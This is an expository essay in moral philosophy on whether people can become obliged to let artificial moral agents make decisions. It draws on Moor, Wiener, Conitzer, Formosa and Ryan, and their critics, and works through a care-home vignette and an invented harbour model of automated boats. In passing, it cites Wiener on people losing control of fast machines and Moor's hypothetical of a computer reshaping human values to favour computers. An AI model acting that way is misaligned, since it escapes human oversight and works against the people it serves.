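# Whether Delegating Decisions to Artificial Moral Agents Can Become Morally Obligatory

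## What artificial moral agents are, and what it means to be obliged to use one

An artificial moral agent is a machine or program that selects its actions partly by representing and weighing moral considerations. The term does not imply that the machine is conscious or that anyone could sensibly blame it. Philosophers and computer scientists study such systems in a field called machine ethics, and much of their work is about whether people should build these agents at all, or which decisions people may leave to them. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that in certain circumstances people have a moral duty to let the machine decide.

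Suppose a woman of eighty-four lives alone, and a care system monitors her flat with sensors. She has told the care company not to ring her daughter about every stumble, because the daughter then drives over and talks about nursing homes. One night the sensors show that she has been in the bathroom for fifty minutes. She answers through the speaker and sounds muddled, but she insists that she is fine and repeats that she wants nobody called. The system can wait, which may endanger her health, or it can ring the daughter against her wishes, which intrudes on her privacy and her right to run her own life. People usually ask whether the company may leave such a decision to software. If the software misjudged such nights less often than the night staff did, would the company do wrong by keeping the decision in human hands?

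### Four kinds of ethical machine

Whether the software in this story is a moral agent of any sort depends on how it works. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, published a widely cited classification in 2006 and restated it in two later essays. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor starts with the weakest sense of the term. An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have moral consequences, intended or not. His examples are a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot jockeys that reduced the exploitation of children in Qatar's camel races. Nearly every machine qualifies, including a kettle that can burn your hand. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan object that it makes little sense to call a kettle an "agent".

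An *implicit ethical agent* has moral considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. For example, a cash machine is designed to pay out the right amount, and a cockpit alarm is designed to warn pilots that the ground is close. The cash machine behaves as an honest clerk would, but without any internal representation of honesty. A timer in the old woman's flat that phoned her daughter after sixty minutes without movement would also be an implicit ethical agent.

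*Explicit ethical agents* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. In Moor's phrase, they act from ethics and not merely according to it. In 2009 he could find sophisticated examples only in fiction, such as Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. Formosa and Ryan describe a cruder example that they think engineers could probably build already. Their self-driving car counts the pedestrians in each lane and, when it cannot avoid a crash, steers into the lane with fewer, because its program represents maximising total happiness as the right thing to do. They treat whether anyone should build such a car as a separate question. They also discuss EthEl, a system by the machine ethicists Michael and Susan Anderson for patients who refuse their medicine. EthEl weighs the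 harm of a missed dose against the patient's right to refuse it. A care system that weighed the woman's refusal against the signs of confusion in her voice would do much the same job.

*Full ethical agents* make moral judgements across a wide range of situations, can often justify them, and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

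The debate over delegation concerns explicit agents. Nobody disputes that implicit agents such as cash machines should be reliable, and full agents, which would have minds of their own, would raise different questions, starting with whether anyone may own them. Moor thought that full agents were too ambitious a goal for the time being and that implicit agents were not ambitious enough. Formosa and Ryan further distinguish explicit agents that can handle the moral problems of a single domain from general-purpose ones that could handle almost any situation. The care system is clearly a single-domain agent.

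These boundaries are not sharp. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, conceded that implicit and explicit agents may in some cases differ only in degree. This matters for systems that learn from examples. Formosa and Ryan count a neural network trained on ethical data as potentially explicit if it can adjust to new situations, even though no programmer wrote a principle into it. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, rejects more of the scheme and argues that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. Even if that is right, the care company must still choose whether the software's output or a nurse's judgement determines whether the phone rings, so the question of whether it has a duty to use the software remains.

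### Competence without answerability

In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, Misselhorn (2024) calls explicit agents moral agents "in a functional sense". She thinks information processing can capture at least some aspects of moral behaviour, as it captures chess. A chess program registers the position, works out which moves the rules allow and picks the most promising. Its programmers would lose to it, and they cannot predict or dictate its choice. A functional moral agent processes the morally relevant features of a situation in the same way. Her example is a chatbot that recognises when someone is in a mental crisis and offers help.

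Full moral agents also have consciousness, intentionality and a capacity for critical reflection, and on Misselhorn's view their status is intrinsic. The last surviving human would still be a moral agent, but if the chatbot kept running after humanity died out, it would stop being one, because nobody would be left to interpret the pixels on its screen as an offer of help.

Moor also draws an analogy with chess. A computer can play chess well without consciousness or free will because it needs only adequate information and a good way of processing it. The analogy is weaker than it looks because a moral decision, unlike a chess game, usually doesn't end in a result that both sides accept. Moor recognized this difficulty and proposed testing a machine mainly by asking it to justify its decisions. If its justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, people would have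 inductive evidence of its competence in that area. But a machine could pass this test by giving persuasive reasons that had little to do with how it reached its decisions.

A functional agent is not answerable for what it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, an ability to know and consider the consequences, and freedom to act. Most philosophers agree that today's computers are not moral agents in a sense that would let people hold them responsible. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders take an intermediate position, comparing artificial agents to search-and-rescue dogs. People praise or correct these dogs for what they do but don't consider them responsible for it.

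A duty to delegate therefore falls on people, and the machine has no duty to take over. People could have this duty even if the machine understood nothing, much as hotels must install smoke alarms. Whether delegation leaves a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible, is a separate and much disputed question.

### Delegating, consulting and building

Delegating a decision means letting the machine's decision take effect without a human first deciding the case, whereas consulting a machine means getting its advice and then deciding. Corti, a system that analyses the breathing and speech of emergency callers, estimates how likely the caller is to be at risk of a heart attack and shows the operator the result. Because the operator decides what to do, Formosa and Ryan do not count Corti as an artificial moral agent. The care company would likewise be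 consulting if its software woke a night nurse with a recommendation.

Consulting a system can become close to delegating to it even when the official procedure stays the same. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook the plane for an attacking military aircraft. The crews of two nearby warships had identified it correctly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their captains did not dispute the error because they assumed that the cruiser's automated Aegis defence system had given its crew information that they themselves lacked. People were formally in charge throughout, as is a nurse who approves every recommendation within two seconds.

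Delegation can cover a single decision or a whole class of them. The woman in the flat might tell the system, before a bad night, that she will leave it to its judgement this once. The company might hand over every night-time alert in four hundred flats. She knows roughly what she is agreeing to, whereas the company decides once, in advance, and can go only by the system's record. It must expect the system to make some mistakes that a competent nurse would have recognised at once, in exchange for fewer mistakes overall. Public offices in several countries already delegate whole classes of decisions in this way, though to systems that are implicit agents at most. Computers there largely settle student loans, social benefits, speeding fines and tax returns, and discretion has moved from the officials who once met the citizen to the managers and programmers who turn the law into algorithms.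 A claim that machines decide better is primarily about a class of cases, because a record over many decisions does not guarantee that any particular one will be right.

A duty to build an artificial moral agent does not entail a duty to use it. Formosa and Ryan observe that one such agent in a laboratory does not erode anybody's moral skills, and it may still be useful for research. The Andersons claim that their work on MedEthEx, a program for dilemmas in medical ethics, brought out a principle that nobody had stated explicitly before. A researcher could have an excellent reason, even a duty, to build such a program and then switch it off. A machine's competence does not entail a duty to use it either. In Moor's example, a robot might be perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal, but she could still justifiably prefer to choose it herself.

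This matters for reading the literature, where being "for" artificial moral agents often means favouring their development. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues reviewed ten papers from 2017 to 2024 and found that one openly favoured advancing the technology, two opposed it and seven took no side. One reviewer gathered the sample by following citations, so the count is a poor guide to what philosophers in general believe. The paper in favour, by Formosa and Ryan, concludes that people have strong reasons to go on responsibly developing and using such agents in certain contexts, which is a weaker claim than that they are obliged to.

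### What kind of duty, and whose

Moral philosophers use two terms for that distinction. A *pro tanto* duty has real weight, but other moral reasons can outweigh it. An *all-things-considered* obligation is what one must do once every moral reason is taken into account. The British philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 gave the classic account of duties that can yield to other duties, used the example of a promise to meet a friend. If you pass an accident on the way and can help the victims, you ought to stop, even if that means breaking the promise. The promise was still a real duty, and you usually owe your friend something for breaking it, such as an apology.

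Some apparently opposed claims about delegation are compatible on these terms. The care company can have a pro tanto duty to use whatever system misses the fewest emergencies, and another to respect what its clients have refused. Moor's best-known case for a machine decision-maker has the same structure. He thought the human relief effort in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina was dangerously incompetent, and that a robot able to track large amounts of information might have distributed aid more competently and with less bias. That is a weighty reason to let the machine decide who gets help first, but it becomes an all-things-considered obligation only if there is no weightier reason against it. Moor claimed only that there might be a good ethical argument for using the robot.

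Who bears the duty matters as much as how strong it is. An individual might have to let a car drive itself. Professionals generally owe their clients more than a neighbour would, so a nurse could be obliged to rely on a system that a daughter may decline to use. Institutions are often the only ones able to compare human and machine performance, because they choose the equipment and hold the records. A state can license a system, pay for it or compel its use. A duty at one of these levels does not automatically pass to another. If a state ought to permit driverless cars, it does not follow that anyone must buy one, and a person who cannot afford a safer system has no duty to use it. It also matters whose affairs are being decided. Someone who delegates a decision about her own dinner wrongs nobody, but the company is deciding about another person's bathroom door and telephone.

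### How changed facts can create a duty

Nobody had a duty to delegate anything to an artificial moral agent in 1950, because there were none. If such a duty arose later, morality need not have changed, because what many moral principles require depends on the means and knowledge people have. For example, anyone who imposes risk on others owes them due care. For a century, drivers met that requirement by staying sober and watching the road. Formosa and Ryan write that if self-driving cars turn out to be much better at driving than people are, people should give up driving. The principle of due care would be the same, but the new option would change what it requires. They suggest that the same is perhaps true of certain moral decisions.

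New knowledge can have the same effect as a new option. In the early days of the internet, a programmer released a computer worm, a self-copying program, as an experiment. It spread much faster than he had expected. Whether he was negligent is debatable, because people knew so little about worms then. We would not accept surprise as an excuse from someone who did the same today.

A duty that depends on facts can lapse when those facts change, so the care company would have to re-examine its obligation after a software update, or if it moved the system from flats to a hospital ward. People can also create such a duty by changing the facts themselves. A company that cuts its night staff to one nurse for four hundred flats makes the software the better decision-maker by making the human alternative worse. It may then be obliged to let the software decide, even though it may have been wrong to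 cut the staff. Some philosophers think technology as a whole is moving people into a similar position as it grows more complex and more closely networked.

Stripped of its examples, the argument for a duty to delegate runs as follows.

1. Whoever is in charge of a class of decisions that affect other people owes those people due care, and due care rules out keeping a clearly worse decision-maker when a better one is available.
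2. For this class of decisions, an available machine decides better than the humans in charge would, even if they took its advice.
3. No other moral reason outweighs that advantage.
4. Therefore those in charge ought, all things considered, to let the machine decide.

The first two premises yield a pro tanto duty, and the third turns it into an obligation. The second premise's clause about advice matters because if a nurse who consults the software does as well as the software alone, the company has a reason to have nurses consult it but no reason yet to delegate decisions to it.

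Critics raise three main objections to the argument. The first is to the second premise, because they doubt that machine moral judgement is reliable enough, especially in cases unlike those on which its record rests. The other two are to the third premise. One concerns responsibility, since a person harmed by a decision may be entitled to an answer from somebody who made it. The other concerns the autonomy of the woman who asked for nobody to be called and of the nurses, who may become worse at making decisions on such nights once they no longer have to. Some of these critics think that saving enough lives could outweigh the loss of responsibility or autonomy. Others think that no improvement in outcomes could, however good the machine.

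## The argument from complexity and networked systems

One argument for a duty to delegate starts from the conditions in which people make decisions. According to the abstract of Roland Poellinger's *Moralisches Entscheiden in künstlichen Systemen* ("Moral Decision-Making in Artificial Systems"), published in the German journal *merz*, using artificial moral systems becomes a moral obligation in a world of growing complexity, technological control and digital networks. The abstract gives no premises for this claim. Poellinger cites nothing later than 2014, so he probably wrote before most of the debate described below. Other writers supply premises that could support his conclusion, though most of them stop short of it. The earliest of them, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, saw the same facts as a reason for caution.

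### Why people cannot decide every case

Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that humans can lose control of a machine even though they made it, which many of his contemporaries thought impossible. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But the machine may finish its task long before they do, and then their criticism comes too late to matter. A driver has the same problem if his car hits the wall before he can react to what he sees.

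Wiener's evidence came from board games. Some draughts programs adjusted their strategy based on past games, and after ten to twenty hours of practice they could beat the people who had programmed them. They were still clumsy at finishing off a losing opponent, but their tactics could surprise their programmers. An off switch does not solve this problem, because somebody has to know when to use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

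The old woman has been in the bathroom for fifty minutes, and a nurse could think the matter over in two, which is fast enough. But the care company may not have enough nurses to think about every such night in four hundred flats.

In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives speed and scale as separate reasons for letting machines decide. His example of speed is a self-driving car when an accident happens directly in front of it. The car can brake hard, at some risk to its occupants, or swerve and perhaps hit the car in the next lane. Handing control back to an occupant who has not been watching the road would do little good. His example of scale is deciding whether to show someone a potentially sensitive advertisement. A single bad decision does little harm, but a company makes millions of these decisions and could not reasonably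 have a person make each one.

His third, less obvious reason is that in some cases the moral choice cannot be separated from a calculation that nobody can do by hand. A kidney exchange serves patients who each have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. If Ann's donor suits Ben and Ben's donor suits Ann, the two pairs can swap, and longer cycles can help more patients. With forty possible swaps, each of which may go ahead or not, there are more than a trillion combinations, though many are impossible because they use the same donor twice. It is also unclear whether the exchange should aim only for the largest number of transplants or also consider factors such as a patient's age or dependent children.

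Conitzer argues that if software proposes a few plans for a committee to choose from but does no moral reasoning of its own, it may omit the best plan, and that a list of all the reasonable plans would be far too long to read. With a short list, the committee would appear to be consulting the software, when the software had already made most of the moral choice by selecting the plans.

Conitzer has four further reasons, which owe less to complexity:

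- A machine may predict consequences better than people can, for instance the effects of a new drug, and may be unable to put its grounds into words.
- A fixed system is open to testing on many inputs and does not take bribes.
- People judge badly when they are tired, drunk or personally involved. Conitzer imagines a program that holds back an unwise late-night email, but which must consider that the email may be warning a friend about a dangerous man.
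- Machines can be cheaper. A government might automate a health hotline even though callers would be better off with a trained person, and spend the savings on preventive health campaigns.

Conitzer does not claim that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks in any of these cases. He wrote the list partly to help opponents of automation understand why others go ahead with it, and he pairs each reason with a risk. Where the machine decides because there are too many cases, staff can review a sample and check the important ones more often. In the kidney exchange, a committee can compare the machine's plan with one of its own. But where the machine decides because people are too slow, nobody can review a decision before it takes effect, and Conitzer sees no inherent limit on how bad the result could be. This makes it harder to derive a duty to delegate from speed, since people are least able to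 catch the machine's mistakes where, once it is running, they have the least choice about delegating.

### The missing step

Machine ethicists have used facts of this kind to argue that machines need moral capacities. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) collect several such statements in order to attack them. In 2006 Colin Allen and colleagues wrote that it will become more important for systems to have "ethical subroutines" as they grow more sophisticated and operate on their own in more environments. Allen and Wendell Wallach later called artificial moral agents "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable". Misselhorn (2018) argued in lecture slides that the more complex and autonomous machines become, the more they must regulate their own behaviour, and that they then get into situations that demand moral decisions, so it is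 necessary to develop machines with some capacity to make such decisions independently.

If we add what Wiener and Conitzer say about human limits, the argument looks like this.

1. Some machines operate in settings so varied that their designers cannot foresee every situation.
2. Some of those situations call for a moral decision.
3. In some of these, people cannot decide case by case, because the machine acts too fast or too often, or because the moral choice is part of a calculation beyond them.
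4. A machine that takes moral considerations into account will act better there than one that does not.
5. Therefore machines that operate in such settings should be able to take moral considerations into account.

Poellinger's conclusion does not follow from this. The fifth step is about what a machine must be like if people use it in a certain way. Someone who keeps a tiger ought to have a strong cage, but it does not follow that anyone ought to keep a tiger. The argument needs two more steps to establish a duty to delegate.

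6. People ought to have machines operating in those settings, in preference to human, slower or simpler arrangements.
7. Therefore people ought to let machines make some moral decisions.

The argument depends almost entirely on its sixth step, which neither Wiener nor Conitzer defends. Wiener came close to rejecting it. He thought that people's understanding of their machines should develop at the same pace as the machines' performance. He also advised against switching on a machine that runs too fast for people to interfere, unless they are quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

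One possible defence of the step is that the machine makes better decisions. If the software in the flats misses fewer emergencies than the nurses do, the company has a reason to use it, however complex the world is. This is the argument from safety, and complexity adds little to it except an explanation of why the nurses do worse. Another defence depends on the network itself. When many people deal with one another all day, the best way for one of them to decide can depend on how the others decide, so a machine that was a poor choice one year may become the right choice the next, even if the machine has not improved.

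### How other people's choices can create the duty

In a hypothetical harbour crowded with several thousand small boats, each boat has either a human skipper or a machine that steers and decides who gives way. Some of these decisions are moral, as when one boat is carrying a man with a head injury to hospital, another is carrying schoolchildren, and there isn't enough safe water for both. In invented figures, there are 10 harms per million encounters between two human skippers, 12 per million between a human and a machine, and 1 per million between two machines. The machines exchange their intentions instantly and almost never misread each other. Humans and machines misread each other slightly more often than two humans do.

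Suppose a skipper called Marta is deciding whether to delegate, a share *s* of the other boats have already done so, and she meets boats at random. If she keeps steering, her encounters cause 10(1 − *s*) + 12*s* = 10 + 2*s* harms per million. If she delegates, they cause 12(1 − *s*) + 1*s* = 12 − 11*s*. Delegating therefore saves 13*s* − 2 harms per million encounters, which is zero when *s* is 2/13, or about 15%.

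| Share of other boats that delegate | Harms if Marta steers | Harms if she delegates | Harms she prevents by delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 12.0 | −2.0 |
| 10% | 10.2 | 10.9 | −0.7 |
| 50% | 11.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 11.8 | 2.1 | 9.7 |

When few boats in the harbour are automated, Marta causes more harm by delegating than by steering, so due care gives her a reason to keep steering. Once more than about 15% are automated, the same principle gives her a reason to delegate. When nine boats in ten are automated, she causes nearly six times as many harms by steering as she would by delegating, although the machine has not changed and she steers as well as she did when everyone thought her a careful skipper.

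This is the most interesting form of the argument from complexity, because it can create a duty to delegate to a machine that would have done worse than a human in the old harbour. It also shows that whether the machine is "better than" the human depends on the other agents operating alongside it.

The figures for the harbour as a whole are less encouraging. If every boat has the same chance *s* of being automated, total harm is 10 + 4*s* − 13*s*² per million encounters. It rises to a peak of about 10.3 when 15% of boats have delegated, and returns to 10 only at about 31%. Between 15% and 31%, each new machine makes the harbour safer, but it is still more dangerous than before anyone delegated. People who delegate early, in the hope of starting a trend, impose extra risk on others for a benefit that may never arrive, because the trend could stall at, say, a quarter of the boats.

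So if anyone has a duty at the start, it is the harbour authority rather than the individual skipper, because the authority can change many boats at once or give the machines their own hours. Once most boats have delegated, Marta has a duty to delegate too. She may reasonably complain that she was doing no wrong until her neighbours changed the harbour around her. I think this complaint has some force on the question of who should pay for her machine, but much less on whether she may go on causing ten avoidable harms per million encounters.

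The arithmetic in the example doesn't depend on the machines weighing moral considerations. If they nearly always avoid collisions by signalling to each other, they could be implicit ethical agents, like the cash machine. A duty to use artificial *moral* agents therefore requires both halves of the argument. The network gives people a reason to hand over the steering, and the remaining conflicts, such as the one between the injured man and the schoolchildren, give them a reason to want machines that can do more than avoid collisions.

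### Mixed traffic and shared settings

Roads are the obvious real case. Human drivers rely on habits learned from other human drivers, such as creeping forward at a junction to show that they mean to go, or expecting the car ahead to take a gap that a human driver would normally take. An automated car that stops for an uncertain shape at the kerb may be very cautious and still surprise the driver behind. Crash statistics are needed to determine whether mixed traffic is more dangerous than all-human traffic, but the harbour example explains why the answer would matter morally.

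It also shows which facts to change. Let *a* be the harm rate between two humans, *b* between a human and a machine, and *c* between two machines, where *b* is greater than *a* and *a* is greater than *c*. Delegating then starts to prevent harm when the share of others who delegate exceeds (*b* − *a*) / (2*b* − *a* − *c*). Early delegation does harm only because *b* is higher than *a*. If better signals between boats reduced *b* from 12 to 10, making it equal to *a*, the threshold would fall to zero and the first few machines would cause no net harm.

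Engineers and governments can reduce *b* on the road in several ways. Engineers can make automated cars behave more as human drivers expect, even where this means copying habits that are not especially safe. Governments can require people to drive more predictably, for example by fitting their cars with devices that hold them to the speed limit. This places a burden on people who never chose to share the road with automated cars, though they are already required to keep to the speed limit. Governments can also separate automated cars from human drivers.

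Scott Robbins proposes a version of separation that he calls envelopment. A dishwasher works safely because it washes dishes inside a box, where it cannot hit anybody. The box for automated cars would be a zone with special signs and markings, and without human drivers, pedestrians or cyclists. Formosa and Ryan object that people everywhere else would still be exposed to more dangerous human drivers. A car could also still face a moral decision inside the zone if another car broke down in front of it or an animal got through the fence. The first objection assumes that automated cars are safer than human drivers outside the zone. In the harbour, that assumption is false until enough boats have changed, so envelopment could be a sensible first stage even if it would be a bad permanent arrangement.

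The machines must also be compatible with each other. Formosa and Ryan leave open whether users, manufacturers or regulators should choose a car's ethical settings, and they cite the philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller on the question. The harbour example suggests why this choice cannot be entirely private. Suppose owners may set their machines to put their own boat first, and this raises harms between two machines from 1 to 9. The threshold then rises from 15% to 40%, and a fully automated harbour is only slightly safer than a fully human one. Each owner may still do better with the selfish setting, whatever the others choose. If they all choose it, most of the benefit that was supposed to create the duty disappears.

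A common setting would solve this problem, but someone would have to impose it. Marta would then be delegating the steering to a machine and the choice of its priorities to a regulator. She might have good reasons to accept the first but not the second, particularly if she thinks the regulator has given too little weight to the injured man.

### Are such machines needed at all?

All this assumes that machines will have to make moral decisions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins deny that this is inevitable. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a nursing home is in a morally charged situation because it could hurt a frail resident, but people train it to be safe and nobody demands that it reason about ethics. Corti, a system that warns emergency operators of possible heart attacks, is also in a morally charged situation without having a moral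 role.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins then pose a dilemma for those who think moral machines are inevitable. If machines in places such as hospitals will have a moral role, somebody has to give them that role, and nothing forces anyone to do so. If they will not, they raise no new issue, because hospitals have had coffee machines and microwaves for years. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz has written that any ordinary situation can become morally charged if a machine's action or inaction might hurt someone. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that the possibility of harm cannot be enough to require moral reasoning, because we would then have to give it to industrial robots and, if leaking personal data counts as harm, to fridges and kettles.

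They respond to the argument from complexity by proposing restrictions on where complex machines may operate. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, could not predict its next move. But the program did not need moral reasoning, because it only played Go, where an unexpected move could not hurt anyone.

Formosa and Ryan accept much of this. They agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, and that the fact that something is inevitable is no reason to favour it. But they think some machines need moral capacities, namely those that meet two conditions. First, the machine must face a situation where somebody will be harmed if it does nothing, where it must weigh one person's safety against another's, or where safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. Second, passing the decision to a person must be impossible, too slow, too inefficient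 or otherwise inappropriate. An automated car in an emergency meets both conditions, as may a robotic triage nurse without enough medicine for its patients. AlphaGo does not, because it can be kept harmless by confining it to a board game, which is not possible with a car.

The care system meets the first half of the condition, because the woman's safety conflicts with her refusal. Whether it meets the second half depends on how many nurses the company employs, and hiring a few more might be enough to take the case off Formosa and Ryan's list. "Too inefficient" is the weakest of their conditions because it makes a machine's need to make a moral decision depend on a company's budget.

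The dispute is partly about terminology. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reserve the term "artificial moral agent" for robots whose moral reasoning goes beyond safety and security. In a joint reply, the machine ethicists Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019) also count implicit ethical agents. Artificial moral agents are already widespread under this wider definition, while the need for them is easier to doubt under the narrower one. Only the narrower definition matters for the duty discussed here.

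Sison and Redín (2021) later responded to both sides in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*. Writing in the Aristotelian tradition, they mostly agree with van Wynsberghe and Robbins, but they think the deeper problem is that a machine can choose only the means to a goal its algorithm has fixed. In response to the claim that moral machines are inevitable, they point out that an automated car must decide alone in an emergency only because people earlier decided to put it on the road. Lawmakers could forbid this or require a human in every such decision. They also argue that the existence of moral machines would create no duty to use them, just as a government that owns landmines has no duty to lay them.

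They also respond to the situations Formosa and Ryan describe. If the worry is that a robot will stand by while somebody drowns, a town can put a barrier along the river or build a separate rescue robot. Machines handle conflicts between two people's safety, or between safety and freedom, only if people let them. They find it odd to cite complexity as a reason for introducing moral machines while ignoring the complexity those machines add.

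Some of their evidence is out of date. In 2021 they saw signs that commercial pressure was easing, since Uber and Lyft had sold their self-driving businesses and observers now expected the change to take thirty years. Waymo, the one large company they mention as remaining, has since started running driverless taxis in several American cities. This doesn't refute their main point, because those taxis also operate by permission.

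The critics seem to me to be right about inevitability, because a city that can refuse to license such machines has a choice. But this removes only one bad defence of the sixth step. Showing that people could keep the machines off the road does not show that they should, and if a ban would lead to deaths, those who impose it need to justify them. The comparison with landmines is misleading here, because nobody's life depends on laying a mine in the way that a patient's might depend on faster triage. Sison and Redín have a good reply to the argument that the existence of moral machines creates a duty to use them. They need a different reply to the argument from benefits, and they mostly offer doubt that the benefits are real.

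Defenders of moral machines say both that complex machines are unpredictable and that the public could trust them if they had moral competence. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think these claims are inconsistent, an objection that goes deeper than the dispute about inevitability. Formosa and Ryan answer that we can trust someone because we understand the values she acts from, even when we can't predict each act. Anyone can predict that a simple bomb will explode. A weapon with built-in ethical constraints might not explode if it detects a child, which makes it less predictable and, in that respect, better. This answer works if people have good evidence that the constraints will hold in situations the designers never thought of. Those situations are the ones that matter under the argument's first premise, but they are also the ones for which such evidence is hardest to get.

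### Should people simplify first?

If complexity is the problem, people could reduce it before delegating decisions. Conitzer mentions the possibility that we should have no self-driving cars, or should work harder to protect our systems from attack so that fewer emergencies arise. He sets this aside because he wants to show only that a human cannot take over at the last second. But anyone arguing for a duty to delegate must consider such alternatives. For example, a harbour authority cannot justifiably claim that it must automate the boats if it has never considered widening the channel.

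Suppose that a wider channel would cut harms between human skippers from 10 per million encounters to 0.5. An all-human harbour would then be safer than the fully automated one, where the rate is 1, and the authority would have no safety reason to bring in machines. If the wider channel would cut the rate only to 6, full automation would still be safer once complete, but the authority would have to weigh the remaining difference against the burdens of the transition and whatever else the skippers would lose.

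People would lose much more by simplifying some systems than others. The advertising company can avoid most of its moral decisions by no longer selling the sensitive advertisements, and it would mainly lose revenue. I find it hard to see how a company could have a duty to automate a moral choice that it could simply avoid. A kidney exchange could confine itself to direct swaps between two pairs, which are much easier to work out, but some patients who would have received a kidney through a longer cycle would then go without. The complexity there comes from human biology and the number of people who need help, and nobody is to blame for it.

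In other cases the people in charge can't simplify the system, because somebody else sets the pace. A hospital under cyberattack can't control how fast the attackers act. It can disconnect some of its equipment from outside networks, and often should, but it also needs laboratory results and patient records to arrive quickly. Even so, its managers could ask which connections they need before concluding that only a machine can defend them all.

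Those in charge therefore have a duty to simplify first if they can do so and would give up less than they would risk by delegating. If they caused the complexity, they also owe something to the people they exposed to it. But like the care company that cut its night staff, they may still have to delegate if it's too late to restore the simpler arrangement.

The opposite course is to connect everything and require everyone to delegate. A law requiring this in the harbour would need more justification than a lower rate of harm, even though that rate is lowest only when no human is steering. Marta can meet her duty of care by staying out of the crowded channel, so the authority could ban human steering there and still allow it in the outer bay. The authority would probably also have to help owners who cannot afford a machine. The law would also force some people to accept a ranking of lives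 that they reject, which is more serious than forcing them to carry lifejackets.

Full connection also brings dangers. If the boats avoid each other by reporting to a central system, whoever runs that system knows where everyone has been. An intruder or a single fault could misdirect every boat at once. If the harbour has ten million encounters a year, full automation prevents 90 harms a year, or 900 in a decade, so a disaster that happened once in ten years would have to cause 900 harms to cancel the gain. That would be a very large disaster for a harbour of small boats. The corresponding event is easier to imagine in a national road network or a hospital system, and several quiet years would be little evidence of how likely it is. A more modest design, in which boats signal only to their neighbours, might allow 2 harms per million encounters where the central system allows 1. Many people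 would accept the extra harm to make the harbour harder to take over.

### Complexity that defeats machines too

Machines often do better relative to people as problems get harder, and the argument from complexity usually assumes this, but some problems can become too large for any computer to solve in a manageable time. Conitzer notes that even finding the largest possible number of transplants is computationally hard, which roughly means that no known method is sure to find the best answer in a reasonable time once the problem becomes large. If the work doubles with each additional element, a machine a million times faster than a committee can handle only about twenty more elements in the same time.

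Moral decisions in a network can easily involve too many options to compare. Suppose thirty boats approach a narrow entrance, and each can turn left, turn right or hold its course. The first move alone has about 206 trillion possible combinations, and a machine would also have to judge which of them were fair. It could not compare them all before the boats collided, so it would have to use shortcuts, and those shortcuts contain moral choices. For example, a program that ignores unlikely outcomes also ignores the people those outcomes would affect.

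One traditional shortcut is a simple rule that everybody knows, such as which boat gives way when two are crossing. Such rules work partly because they make the other boats predictable, and human skippers can follow them as well as machines can. In some settings, the best response to complexity may be a rule of this sort rather than an artificial moral agent.

Where simple rules aren't enough, a machine needs to find a better answer than people would to be worth using, but not necessarily the best one. In the kidney exchange, a committee that could never have produced the machine's plan can still check that no donor appears in it twice, count the transplants, and compare the total with its own. If the machine's plan gives kidneys to everyone in the committee's plan and to four more patients, the committee would need a very good reason to refuse it. If it helps four more patients but leaves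 out two who were in the committee's plan, the count alone doesn't settle whether to accept it, and the members have to decide what the exchange owes those two.

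## The argument from safety: when a machine decides with less harm

The argument from safety rests on due care alone. If a machine would make a decision with less harm to others, and using it would be only a small burden, then a person who insists on deciding exposes others to extra danger to stay in charge. This argument is simpler than the one from complexity but depends more on evidence, because it fails wherever the machine is not safer.

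### Moor's test of competence

Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, set out an early version of the argument from safety when the best evidence of machine competence was a draughts program and a few systems for chemists and doctors. He held that people have to examine a computer's record to judge how well it decides, and that how much the record shows depends on the kind of decision. Someone who regularly picks winning horses need not explain her method, because each bet clearly wins or loses. A professor's grades have no such clear standard, so anyone checking them also has to examine his reasons. The same was true of MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics and could explain its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable but also disagreed with one another.

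Moor then considered three rules that would limit computers however competent they became, and he rejected all of them as general rules. One would bar computers from any decision that people want to make. Moor agreed that a computer that chose which shoe you put on first would be a pointless intrusion. But if a computer's diagnoses and treatments would save many lives, he saw "a powerful moral argument" for letting it decide, even if people would rather decide themselves. Another rule would reserve for people whatever they do better. Moor replied that some work, such as prolonged space travel, is so dull or dangerous that it may be right to accept somewhat worse decisions from a machine to spare people the work.

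Moor imagined computer-driven cars that greatly reduced deaths and injuries, with an accident rate that soared whenever a human took over. In that case, he thought, there would be a persuasive argument for not letting people take over. His example counts against an otherwise attractive rule, which would forbid any decision that people cannot override.

Moor's one exception was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or their priorities. People judge other decisions by these values and have no further standard for judging the values themselves, so a computer that changed them might, for example, promote the welfare of computers at human expense. Moor thought the exception would rule out very little, because people rarely change their basic values. He also said people have a continuing responsibility to ask what exactly a computer is competent to do, how that competence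 has been shown, and why using a computer in that situation is better.

### Ship radios and the price of a precaution

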